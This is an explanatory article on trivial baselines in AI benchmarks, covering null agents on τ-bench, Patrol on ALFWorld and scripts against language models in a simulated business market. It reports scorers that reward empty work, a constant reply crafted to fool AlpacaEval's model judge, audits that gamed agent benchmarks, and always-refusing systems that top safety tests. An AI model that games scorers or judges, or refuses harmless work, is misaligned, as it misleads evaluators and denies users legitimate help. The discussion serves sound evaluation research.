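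It is better to show wins, losses and ties separately. Some benchmarks, including *WhatIf-Bench*, count a tie as half a win, which pulls the win rate towards 50% when a script usually gives the same answer as the model. Finley beat the constant forecast 28 times, lost 72 times and tied 2,703 times, so counting ties this way would give a win rate of 49.2%.

### Is the lead real?

A model can also beat a script because it happened to get favourable cases. Suppose the refund company tests a second model, which gets 58 of the 100 cases right, against 55 for the script that always grants the refund. Here is how their results overlap:

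| | Script right | Script wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 39 | 19 |
| Model wrong | 16 | 26 |

The two tie on 65 cases, so the three-point lead comes from the other 35, which split 19 to 16. Chance alone could easily produce a split that uneven.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired comparison for situations like this. This method subtracts the script's score from the model's on each case, which gives 1, 0 or -1. The differences average 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.594. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of cases gives a standard error of 0.059. The 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or -8.6 to +14.6 percentage points.

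Since the interval includes zero, the company can't tell whether the model is better than the script. It also can't conclude that they are equally good, because a lead of 14 points would fit the data too. If the model and script continued to disagree at the same rate, the company would need about 1,500 cases for the interval around an observed three-point lead to exclude zero. It would need about 3,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size.

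Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of cases would give a wider interval, from about -10.7 to +16.7. Pairing narrows the interval when both systems tend to succeed on the same cases. The effect is often large for two language models, which tend to fail on the same questions. It can be smaller with a script, because whether a constant answer is right doesn't depend on how hard the question is.

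Li and colleagues used paired differences to compare models with one another. To compare a model with the base rate, they instead checked whether the constant forecast's score fell outside the model's own interval. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.210, with an interval from 0.200 to 0.220, so they couldn't distinguish it from the constant forecast, which scored 0.216. Comparing the two question by question might have distinguished them, since the constant forecast's score also depends on which questions are included.

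In a simulation, pairing means running the model and the script on the same seeds, the numbers that fix the simulation's random events, so that both can face the same customers and the same bad luck. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that with *n* seeds, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by 2/*n* times the covariance of the two results. The paper tested this on an economic simulation, comparing tax policies with and without a universal basic income over 44 runs. The estimated effect on wealth inequality was -0.039 (on a scale from 0 to 1), with a paired interval from -0.052 to -0.027. Without pairing, the interval ran from -0.097 to +0.018, which includes zero, so the same runs would have been inconclusive. However, pairing makes the interval wider if good seeds for one system tend to be bad for the other.

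A language model can act differently on each run even when the simulation's seed is fixed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Prediction noise can easily exceed a small lead over a baseline. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

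Repeating the test reduces prediction noise. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), detecting a one-point difference between two agents takes 36 runs of each at a typical level of noise. A script that always does the same thing has no prediction noise, so by the same arithmetic, comparing a model with it would take one run of the script and about 18 of the model. But repetition doesn't reduce data noise, because the refund company would still have only 100 cases however many times the model answered them.

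Even the number of cases can be misleading if many of them are alike. Miller shows that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error is about three times as large when the calculation accounts for this grouping. The kiosk cases come from templates, so they may need the same correction. Finley's forecasts may need it too, because one storm system can threaten several neighbouring districts on the same afternoon. If all 2,803 forecasts were independent, the 95% interval would put him between 0.9 and 2.3 points behind the constant forecast, but the real uncertainty is probably larger.

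## What does it mean when an agent that does nothing earns points?

On most benchmarks, a null agent, which takes no action, ought to score zero. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, it scored 38%.

τ-bench tests language models as customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. The agent gets a policy document, tools for looking up and changing records, and a simulated customer to talk to. When the conversation ends, the scorer compares the database with the one that a correct run would have left behind. On some tasks, it also looks for a required piece of text in the agent's replies.

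Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund, but the ticket is non-refundable. The agent should look up the booking, apply the fare rules and refuse. A correct refusal changes nothing in the database, and the task doesn't require the agent's reply to contain any particular text, so the scorer checks only whether the database is unchanged. An agent that ends the conversation without reading the request also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too.

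*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

GPT-4o must have failed some of the tasks that the null agent passes, because passing all of them would have given it at least 38%. Those tasks require only that the database stay unchanged, so unless its runs crashed, GPT-4o must have changed records that it should have left alone. That is a real fault in a customer-service agent, but scoring below the null agent doesn't mean that GPT-4o had no skill at customer service.

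The null agent looks even better on pass^k, τ-bench's measure of consistency, which is the share of tasks an agent gets right in all *k* attempts. A model's score usually falls as *k* grows because the model acts differently from run to run. The null agent does the same thing every time, so its score stays at 38% for any *k*.

The free points also make a model's total hard to interpret. Suppose a model scores 60% on the airline tasks, of which the null agent passes 38%. If the model passed every task the null agent passes, it solved 35% of the remaining tasks. If it failed all of those, it solved 97% of the remaining tasks. Only task-by-task results can show where the model falls between these extremes.

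### Has anyone repaired τ-bench?

The retail tasks still had the flaw in September 2026. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) fed recorded runs through τ-bench's released scorer and found that an empty run passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks. The 6% reported in 2025 would be about seven tasks, and neither paper explains the difference.

The scorer worked well in other respects. It gave full marks to a recorded run that deserved to pass, and zero to the same run after Zhang and colleagues corrupted one of its database entries. A run with a wrong answer also got zero. But the scorer doesn't distinguish a considered refusal from no response at all.

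Zhang and colleagues didn't test the airline tasks, where the problem was much larger, so their result doesn't show whether those have changed. Even if τ-bench's successors, τ²-bench and τ³-bench, fix the problem, scores already published on the original still include the points an agent can earn by doing nothing.

A good score for doing nothing doesn't always mean a benchmark is flawed. In a simulated market, for example, staying out can be a sensible decision. But τ-bench's refusal tasks are supposed to test whether an agent can apply the airline's rules, and an agent that does nothing can pass them without knowing the rules exist.

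### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist asks

Zhu and colleagues turned problems like this into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions for people who build or use agent benchmarks. One question is whether the benchmark's report includes the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Another is whether the correct final state is complex enough that an agent can't reach it through trivial changes. A third is whether the benchmark includes an oracle.

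Zhu and colleagues applied the list to ten popular benchmarks, and only GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, met the item on trivial agents. That was a generous reading, because GAIA's paper reports results for a search engine, which they accepted as a trivial agent.

A benchmark misses this item if its builders didn't publish a null score, even if that score would be low. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, the agent has to fix a bug in a code repository, so an agent that does nothing should score zero. Running that agent would still be easy, and readers would no longer have to take the zero on trust.

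Reporting a trivial-agent baseline was still rare in 2026. In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) assessed their new benchmark and five similar ones against the checklist, and only theirs reported such a baseline.

MultiVerse, published in November 2026, gives agents errands to run across simulated versions of 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe. Its do-nothing agent sends one fixed, uninformative reply and calls no tools. It solved 0 of 397 tasks, so agents earn no credit for inaction on this benchmark. The best combination of model and harness, GPT 6 Astra with OpenHands, averaged 70.0%.

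Two features of the benchmark help explain the zero. Every stored solution uses at least three different tools across at least two services, so the tasks require some work. An attempt must also pass every check that applies to it. Ordinary code inspects the final state of the services, and language-model judges examine the changes to the records, the final message and whether the agent followed any special instructions. If a request is only for information, a judge checks that information. τ-bench has no such check on its refusal tasks.

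A null agent never guesses, though, so its score of zero doesn't show whether other agents can pass by guessing. In one group of MultiVerse tasks, the agent needs a detail that only the user knows, such as a new time for a family dinner. In 29.5% of attempts on these tasks, the agent never got a reply from the user, usually because it hadn't asked anything. About 4.7% of those attempts passed anyway, often because the agent's default choice happened to match the right answer.

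### The stored solution must pass and the inactive agent must fail

Builders can catch free points by running the stored solution and a null agent on each task before they test any model. In the Harbor harness, each run starts in a clean environment and ends with the task's tests. Each combination of results suggests a different problem.

| Stored solution | Inactive agent | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
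| Passes | Fails | The task has passed this check |
| Passes | Passes | The tests accept the starting state |
| Fails | Fails | The solution, the tests or the environment is broken |
| Fails | Passes | The tests may reward the opposite of what the task asks |

MultiVerse's builders did the equivalent of both runs, since they also required every stored solution to pass all its checks on automatic replay.

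A properly written refusal task from τ-bench would belong in the second row. The stored solution passes because refusing is correct, and the inactive agent passes because it changes nothing. An agent's ability to refrain from acting matters a great deal to an airline, and if a builder removed every such task, the benchmark would never test it.

It would be better if a correct refusal left evidence. The task could require the agent to record why it refused, for example that the fare was non-refundable or that the customer had missed a deadline. An agent that does nothing would then fail. The reasons would need to vary from task to task, or a script could enter the same one every time.

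On benchmarks that give partial credit, evaluators should record how many points the inactive agent earns as well as whether it passes. An agent that does nothing could earn 60 points out of 100 and still fall short of a pass mark of 70.

### Subtracting the null score or removing the tasks

Once a benchmark is in use, rewriting its tasks may be impractical. People can instead correct the scores in two simple ways. They can subtract the null agent's score from every model's score, or remove the tasks that the null agent passes and score the models on the rest. The two methods can rank the models differently.

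In the invented refund benchmark, the customer should get a refund in 55 cases and the company should refuse in the other 45. If the grader checks only whether the right amount of money has left the company's account, an agent that does nothing passes the 45 refusal cases.

| | Refund due (55 cases) | No refund due (45 cases) | Total | Total minus null score | Score after removing the 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
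| Null agent | 0 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0% |
| Model A | 20 | 44 | 64 | 19 | 36% |
| Model B | 30 | 30 | 60 | 15 | 55% |
| Script that always pays | 55 | 0 | 55 | 10 | 100% |

Model A leads after subtraction, by 19 points to 15. Model B leads after removal, by 55% to 36%.

Subtracting the same 45 points, the do-nothing agent's score, from every model's score doesn't change the models' order, and neither does dividing by the headroom to get a skill score. The correction only makes the scores easier to interpret, by showing how far each model is above an agent that does nothing.

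Removing the cases that the null agent passes changes the models' order because Model A did better on those cases. Model A wrongly paid one customer, while Model B wrongly paid 15. The null agent passes these cases by doing nothing, but a model that acts can still get them wrong, so they do contain information about the models.

Removing the refusal cases takes away the points a script earns by doing nothing, but the last row of the table shows that the opposite script, which pays everyone, then gets a perfect score.

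Subtracting the null agent's score can also mislead. A model might correctly pay 40 of the 55 customers who are owed money but also pay all 45 who aren't. It would score 40, which is 5 below the null agent. The negative result correctly shows that the model makes more wrong decisions than an agent that does nothing. But it could give the impression that the model can't process a refund, when it correctly processes 40 and the null agent processes none.

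The 55 cases are the right ones for testing whether a model can carry out a refund at all, but the company needs the other 45 as well to decide whether to let the model run the refund desk. The most useful report would give the model's results on each group separately, next to the null agent's. Anyone with task-by-task results for τ-bench could report them the same way.

### When the scorer pays for an empty answer

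Neither correction suits the benchmarks whose scorers give points for plainly wrong results. The null agent on τ-bench at least leaves the database in the right state.

Zhang and colleagues found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Its original 100-point rubric covered qualities such as correctness, completeness and efficiency. When they submitted an empty data file with tidy metadata and a well-kept log of the supposed work, it earned 64.8 points, compared with 98.7 for the correct records.

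The submission contained none of the records the task required, though it wasn't quite the work of a null agent, because someone had written a log. Grading covered the submission's form and the agent's own account of its work, but did not include comparing the records with the true ones. For example, the rubric's correctness check compared the number of rows with the number stated in the submission.

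Subtracting 64.8 from every score would still let invented records earn the same marks as real ones under that rubric, if the paperwork looked right. Zhang and colleagues instead scored submissions against the true records, so an empty file gets zero.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score is evidence of a capability only if an agent needs that capability to succeed. Running a null agent is probably the easiest way to test this, because a faulty scorer can reward an agent that isn't trying to cheat. A benchmark that gives the null agent a zero may still be exploitable in many other ways. In a 2026 audit, Berkeley researchers obtained near-perfect scores on eight agent benchmarks without solving their tasks.

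### Constant answers and model judges

In benchmarks that use a language model as the judge, the equivalent of a null agent is a "null model" that gives the same reply to every question. The best-known example involves AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. For each instruction, the judge model picks the better of two answers, one from the tested model and one from GPT-4 Turbo.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a null model that gave every instruction the same irrelevant reply. It achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval after the benchmark's adjustment for answer length.

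Unlike τ-bench's 38%, the 86.5% is better read as a measure of how much an attacker could inflate a score by manipulating that judge. The researchers designed the reply to interfere with how the judge read the two answers, which took knowledge and effort. An ordinary model is unlikely to produce such a text by accident, so it makes no sense to treat 86.5% as the floor and subtract it from the scores of models that answer normally.

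Designers of later benchmarks had clearer guidance in the 2025 checklist, which has items on evidence of a judge's accuracy and on whether its design resists hostile input. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, failed the item on hostile input. Even without an attack, its judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A", and a do-nothing agent passed 4.4% of the benchmark.

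MultiVerse gives its judges much more information. They see criteria written for the particular task and, depending on the check, a reference answer or a record of what the agent changed. The agent's work must also pass the tests written in ordinary code. Human reviewers audited a sample of the judges' majority decisions and agreed with 92% to 100% of them, depending on the type of check. The judges were weakest on final messages, where they passed 6 of the 38 that the reviewers considered wrong.

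MultiVerse's do-nothing agent also sends the same reply every time and scores zero, which shows that these checks don't give points for an empty phrase. But Yang and colleagues chose an uninformative reply, not one designed to fool a judge, so the score is no evidence that the judges would withstand an attack like the one on AlpacaEval.

### An agent that always refuses looks perfectly safe

Many safety tests reward restraint, so a trivial agent can come first. Suppose a test consists of 100 harmful requests, and the score is the share that a model refuses. A script that refuses everything scores 100%, which ranks it above a model that refuses 95 harmful requests and helps with harmless ones. Similarly, an agent that never opens its email will pass a test of whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in a message.

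The usual remedy is to score usefulness too. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe prompts. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the unsafe prompts but fails all the safe ones.

How the two scores are combined still matters. Suppose the test adds 100 harmless requests to the 100 harmful ones, and the model answers 90 of the harmless ones. Its average is 92.5%, but the script that always refuses gets 50%, which is high for a system that answers no harmless requests.

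A stricter method pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one and gives a point only if the system handles both correctly. The script that always refuses now scores zero, and so does one that always complies. The model scores between 85 and 90, depending on how many of its mistakes fall in the same pairs.

Pairs would also work for τ-bench. Two customers could make the same cancellation request, one with a refundable ticket and the other without, and the agent would have to get both right. An agent that does nothing would earn no points, and neither would one that wrongly paid a refund. But 100 tasks would make only 50 pairs, so the benchmark would need more tasks to separate models with similar scores.

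## What does it mean when a simple script solves the benchmark?

An agent can pass a task by doing nothing. A script can also actually complete every task and still show that the benchmark doesn't require the ability it is supposed to test.

ALFWorld is a set of household chores in a simulated home that is described to the player only in text. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a short script for it named Patrol. In rooms that don't appear in the training games, Patrol completed all 134 chores, while the best of the trained language models they tested completed 91.8%. The transit-kiosk script did well only on routine cases, but no model can beat Patrol's completion rate on these chores.

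### The household tasks

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark that turns tasks from a robot simulator into text games. Each game starts with a list of the furniture and appliances in a room and an instruction such as "put a clean cloth in bathtubbasin". The player types a command and gets back an observation, a line or two of text about what happened and what is visible. In one sample game, the player opens a drawer and finds only a candle, then goes to the countertop, picks up a cloth, washes it in the sink and puts it in the bathtub basin.

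There are six types of task: moving an object, moving it after cleaning, heating or cooling it (three separate types), putting two objects in the same place, and examining an object under a lamp. Cleaning or heating takes one command once the player has the object and is at the right appliance, so much of the work is finding the object.

The benchmark has 3,553 training games and two test sets. The "seen" set has 140 games in rooms from the training games, with the objects rearranged. The "unseen" set has 134 games in new rooms.

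Researchers often use ALFWorld to compare ways of training language models as agents. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) reported a 90.8% success rate for the small model Qwen2.5-7B after training it with GiGPO, which compares the actions a model took from the same situation and reinforces those that led to better results. In *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) still used ALFWorld success rates to show that a new training method beat older ones. According to Chen and Chen, people who treat such scores as progress assume that a successful agent must look for the object, notice when it appears and keep track of what each action did.

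### How Patrol works

Patrol does very little of that. In outline, it looks like this:

```
order = places to look, sorted by how often
        the target was there in the training games
for each place in order:
    go there, and open it if it is closed
    if the target is present:
        take it
        run the remaining steps for this type of task
```

In one unseen game, the task is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. Bowls were often in cabinets in the training games, so Patrol goes to cabinet 6, then cabinet 5, then cabinet 4, checking only whether each has a bowl. It finds one in cabinet 4, takes it, cleans it and puts it away, finishing in ten steps.

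Patrol averages 9.7 steps on the unseen games, well within the limit of 50. ALFWorld also comes with a rule-based expert, which Shridhar and colleagues wrote to generate examples for their own agent to imitate. The expert reads the game state directly, so it has much more information than Patrol, but it solves only 90.3% of the unseen games.

Patrol solves 138 of the 140 seen games (98.6%), and the expert solves 83.6%. In one of Patrol's two failures, the ladle is on a dining table that Patrol searches only after 27 cabinets. Going to 27 closed cabinets and opening each one would take 54 steps, so Patrol runs out of time. In the other, some CDs are on a desk that the game places at the same location as a drawer. Patrol is already at the drawer, so its command to go to the desk does nothing, and it never inspects the desk.

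Patrol has knowledge of the tasks built into it. Chen and Chen worked out the steps for each type of task and wrote them into the script, and the search order comes from thousands of training games. That order works in new rooms because objects in ALFWorld are in much the same kinds of places from room to room. Chen and Chen note that a benchmark with less regular layouts would be harder for a script like this.

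### The list of allowed actions

Patrol doesn't need to read the observations. At every step, the trained agents also receive a list of the commands the game will accept. The command "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is on the list only when the bowl is in cabinet 4 and the player can see it, so an agent can find the bowl by looking for "take" next to "bowl".

Chen and Chen made a second version of Patrol that reads only this list. It also solves all 134 unseen games and 97.1% of the seen ones.

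Shridhar and colleagues, who designed ALFWorld, first trained their agent with a list of candidate commands, but it overfitted and failed every task when they moved it to the visual version of the environment. They dropped the list and made the agent write its own commands. A robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have a list either, since something would first have to work out which actions were possible.

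Removing the list from the prompt doesn't show what today's trained agents perceive. When Chen and Chen tried it, every agent they tested scored zero, partly because the list also shows how to spell object names. The GiGPO-trained Qwen2.5-7B, for example, wrote "coffee table 1" where the game accepts only "coffeetable 1".

### What a perfect script proves

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. If ALFWorld is supposed to measure whether an agent acts on what it observes, Patrol is strong evidence that the benchmark's construct validity is weak, because an agent can get a perfect score with almost none of that ability.

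A script that gets a perfect score doesn't always invalidate a benchmark. A pocket calculator would get full marks in a school arithmetic exam, but the exam still works as long as the pupils have to do the sums themselves. In ALFWorld, the models have roughly the same help as the script, because they train on the same games that supply Patrol's search order, and their prompt lists the allowed actions.

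Patrol shows that an agent can succeed on ALFWorld without much perception, but that doesn't prove that any particular model lacks it. A model that reads every observation carefully could get the same score as one that follows a routine.

Researchers had made this mistake before with a reading test. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences for SNLI, a large dataset for this task, and their habits left clues to the answer. When they needed a false sentence, they often added "not" or "nobody", or wrote about cats because many of the first sentences described photos of dogs.

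Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that read only the second sentence, a test called a partial-input baseline. It labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a similar baseline on ten datasets. It beat always giving the most common answer on six of them, and on one of those six it also beat the best published result from systems that read both sentences. They recommended that every new dataset include such a baseline.

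Gururangan and colleagues also retested three leading models on the examples their classifier got wrong. The best one scored 86.5% on the full test but 72.7% on these examples. The researchers concluded that such models relied heavily on the clues.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, thought this kind of conclusion was too hasty. They picked examples that a simple classifier could get right, mostly from clues in one sentence, and rewrote the other sentence so that the correct answer changed. A model that ignored the rewritten sentence would have kept giving the old answer. RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on the flawed data, usually changed its answer correctly, so it was mostly reading both sentences even though the dataset allowed the shortcut. On the SNLI examples, it was right 76% to 90% of the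 time for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% of the time when an open question became a true statement.

### When a trivial baseline fails

When a trivial baseline fails, that also doesn't show that a benchmark is beyond simple scripts. In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues ran a trivial "action-only" agent on the visual version of ALFWorld. It got no feedback from the environment and scored zero, which they took as a sign that memorising sequences of actions wouldn't work. That is probably true, since the objects move between games. But Patrol, which needs only one more fact at each stop, solves nearly everything in the text version.

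Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, warned that a failed baseline rules out only the shortcut it tests. On SNLI, their classifier scored 70.1% from the second sentence alone. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, even though a noun such as "camera" wouldn't help a person decide whether a boy is crying.

The leak in the action list also had a precedent. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) trained an agent on 12 text adventure games, including Zork I. They then trained it again with every observation and command replaced by a meaningless code, so that "move rug" became something like 0x3a04. The agent with the codes did at least as well, averaging 25% of the available points compared with 21% for the agent with the real text. Both were tested on the same game they had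 practised on, so the agent with the codes could memorise which code to choose in each situation.

Yao and colleagues also pointed out that a list of valid commands reveals the state of the game. If "unlock box" is on the list, there must be a locked box. They asked researchers to try setups without such lists, five years before Patrol used one to get a perfect score.

### Testing what a model reads

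To find out what a model actually uses, Chen and Chen changed the games in ways that a fixed routine can't handle. Their set of tests, named LOOKOUT, includes these changes to complete games:

- **Emptied observations:** the agent gets the true list of actions, but every observation is blank.
- **Decoy actions:** wherever the agent goes, the list offers to take the target object, whether or not it is there.
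- **Silent failures:** 30% of otherwise valid actions on objects fail and leave everything as it was. The only sign is the reply "Nothing happens."
- **Hints:** the instruction names a place where the object is, or a place where it isn't.

The table shows the percentage of unseen games solved by each version of Patrol and by GiGPO-7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B trained with GiGPO. A dash means Chen and Chen give no result.

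| Test | Patrol, reading observations | Patrol, reading the list | GiGPO-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100 | 100 | 91.8 |
| Emptied observations | – | – | 74.6 |
| Decoy actions | 100 | 18.7 | 83.6 |
| Emptied observations and decoys | – | – | 23.9 |
| Silent failures | 33.6 | – | 87.3 |
| True hint | – | – | 99.3 |
| False hint | – | – | 64.9 |

The two versions of Patrol have the same results in the first row but differ as soon as decoys are added. The version that reads the list tries to take the object at the first place it visits, and succeeds only when the object happens to be there.

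GiGPO-7B fits neither pattern. It solves about three-quarters of the games with no observations, so it must rely heavily on the action list. It also does fairly well when the list is full of decoys, so it must use the observations too. With no observations and a list full of decoys, it drops to 23.9%, not far above the list-reading Patrol's 18.7% with decoys.

An agent with a higher success rate doesn't always rely less on one source. Among the smaller 1.5B models, one trained with GRPO beats one trained with an older method, PPO, by 60.5% to 50.7% in ordinary games. But when the observations are emptied, the PPO model leads by 25.4% to 18.7%.

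Chen and Chen also tested single decisions. They stopped games at 1,376 points, edited the observation, the list or both, and measured how much the model's choice changed:

```
responsiveness = chance of the action after the edit
               - chance of the action before the edit
```

The sign is reversed for edits that should make an action less likely. If a model always takes a bowl it can see, and still takes it half the time after an edit removes the bowl, its responsiveness to that edit is 0.5. A model that follows every edit scores 1, and one that ignores them all scores 0.

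GiGPO-7B averages 0.50 for edits to the observation and 0.25 for edits to the list. The 1.5B model trained with the same method shows the opposite pattern, with 0.24 for the observation and 0.44 for the list. As a check, Chen and Chen also made edits that shouldn't matter, such as adding an unrelated object. These edits changed GiGPO-7B's actions about as much as asking the same question twice did.

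The model is worst at detecting whether an action worked. When Chen and Chen replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens.", GiGPO-7B's responsiveness was only 0.03. In the games with silent failures, it repeated the failed action in just 13 of 403 cases. It still won most of those games because it detected the failure later, when its next intended action wasn't possible, but this took 7.4 extra steps per game. Patrol does far worse because it never checks its results. Adding one rule, to repeat any action that gets the reply "Nothing happens.", brings it back to 100%.

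The false hint sent GiGPO-7B to the wrong place first in every unseen game. Following the instruction was sensible, but failing afterwards is harder to justify, since one wasted trip should leave plenty of the 50 steps for an ordinary search.

### Could the tests just be unfamiliar?

Chen and Chen point out that the models never saw decoys or silent failures in training, so they may fail these tests because the games have become unfamiliar. This matters most for the silent failures. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in *TALES* that ALFWorld has only one error message, which doesn't explain what went wrong. In an ordinary game, "Nothing happens." usually means the command was badly worded or impossible, so repeating the command would be pointless. A model that had learned to move on after that message would look inattentive in this test, even though it had learned the right lesson from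 training.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, similarly point out that if deleting part of a model's input changes its answers, the cause could be the missing information or the odd-looking input. They prefer to swap in the corresponding part of another example, which keeps the input looking normal.

GiGPO-7B's 74.6% score with blank observations is the most secure of these results, because the model solved those games without the observations, and an unfamiliar prompt can't explain that success. The drop from 91.8% to 64.9% after a false hint is more ambiguous, because the unfamiliar prompt could have caused some of it.

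Chen and Chen suggest training a comparison agent on the altered games. If that agent passed, lack of practice would be a likely explanation for the original failures. Researchers could also give the altered input to models that never trained on the benchmark. Xu and Gao (2026) did this with a different kind of task in *Auditing Failure Attribution*.

In that task, a language model reads the log of an agent's failed run and picks the step that caused the failure. The benchmark's builders created 311 of the logs by inserting an error into a run of a text-game agent. Doing so accidentally made the agent's written reasoning almost always stop at the faulty step. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

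Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning so that the rule no longer worked. Small models they had trained on the benchmark's answers lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9 points, respectively. One of the small models, Qwen3-8B, lost only 4.5 points before this training, so the added text wasn't very confusing in itself. Every model could have used the shortcut, but only those trained on the benchmark came to depend on it.

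### Using ALFWorld scores anyway

ALFWorld can still show that one training method produces more successful agents than another. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports success rates of 75.8%, 85.5%, 87.8% and 90.1% for four methods used on the same small model. Patrol's perfect score doesn't change that order. But the top method's lead could come from a better search routine or closer reading of the action list, so it isn't evidence that the agent observes its surroundings better.

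The LOOKOUT results also cover only six small models, all versions of Qwen2.5. They aren't evidence about the strongest current models, and neither are the older ALFWorld scores for general-purpose models. In 2025, Cui and colleagues got 83.3% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they used only 12 of the games and a short prompt that didn't list the allowed actions. Patrol's task was easier because its author knew the exact wording of every command.

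Chen and Chen recommend publishing a script's score and a score on altered games next to every success rate. Their tests take 15 to 40 minutes in total per model on a single high-end graphics processor, so time is a poor reason to skip them. They worry that people will train agents to pass these tests without improving the agents' perception. They also accept that reading the action list may be harmless in practice. An agent working in an office program, for example, has good reason to read the menu of available commands.

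## Do language models beat fixed rules at running a simulated business?

Patrol could complete every chore in ALFWorld because each chore has a definite end, but running a business has no such goal to complete. The manager sets prices, buys stock and pays for advertising month after month, and the score is the money left on the last day, so another strategy might always earn more than a script does. In simulations from 2026, the strongest language models beat simple rules, but many others lose to them.

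### Eight companies in one market

In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight companies, each run by a different language model, compete for the same customers over 500 simulated days. Each company starts with $500,000 in cash and the same stock of three products. Once a week, each model can change its company's prices, stock levels, advertising, product development and capacity.

The score is the company's final cash plus the liquidation value of its stock, minus the $516,000 its cash and stock were worth at the start. The company has to make some profitable sales just to score zero, because overheads cost at least $400 a day, or $200,000 over the whole run.

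Two scripts can take a model's place. The first, Rule, follows a fixed policy. It charges the catalogue prices ($40, $75 and $135), refills its stocks to 150, 100 and 50 units, and spends $175 a day on advertising, product development, reliability and customer support. It would stop spending on advertising and product development if its cash fell to $50,000, but that never happened. Rule doesn't use sales, rivals' prices or the number of days left to make decisions.

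The second script, No Action, submits an empty decision every week. Its company still trades because the opening settings stay in force. It charges the same catalogue prices as Rule, but restocks to levels four times as high and spends nothing on advertising or other optional items.

Yan and colleagues chose Rule's settings in 75 separate simulations against eight other companies that also followed fixed rules. They tried 24 combinations of settings on three seeds each, then ran the best one on three new seeds. Rule made an average profit of about $72,000 during the search and $79,500 on the new seeds. Against language models, the same policy lost an average of $47,300. They didn't tune Rule against language models, so a better rule for that market may well exist.

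### The ranking

The main test, from September 2026, has 27 markets on three seeds. Three contain all eight models, and in the other 24, Rule takes one model's seat. Each model therefore has 24 results, as does Rule. The table gives each average and two further comparisons, in thousands of dollars.

| Company run by | Mean score | Lead over Rule in the same seat | Lead over No Action in the same seat (one seed) |
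|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 116.9 | 116.4 | 229.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.4 | 131.6 | 245.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.0 | 23.3 | 132.6 |
| Rule | -47.3 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | -114.5 | 13.6 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | -119.8 | -53.1 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | -159.3 | -55.0 | 38.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | -314.4 | -327.0 | -131.7 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | -434.9 | -460.2 | -338.2 |

Three models finished above Rule and five below it. Rule never went bankrupt, while Doubao Seed 1.8 went bankrupt in nine of its 24 markets.

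No Action, the script that never changes anything, is a much weaker baseline than Rule. On the one seed where both scripts ran, Rule outscored it by roughly $100,000 to $145,000 in every seat. Six of the eight models beat No Action, including three that rank below Rule. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and Doubao Seed 1.8, did worse than No Action.

### Putting Rule in a model's seat

Comparing mean scores isn't quite fair, because the models and Rule don't face the same competition. Each model meets Rule as a rival in 21 of its 24 markets, while Rule never competes with itself. Yan and colleagues therefore also use a method they call matched replacement. They take a model's score from the market with all eight models, then rerun that market on the same seed with Rule in the model's seat. The other seven models keep their seats but can respond differently to Rule.

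```
same-seat lead = model's score against its seven rivals
               - Rule's score in that seat against the same seven
```

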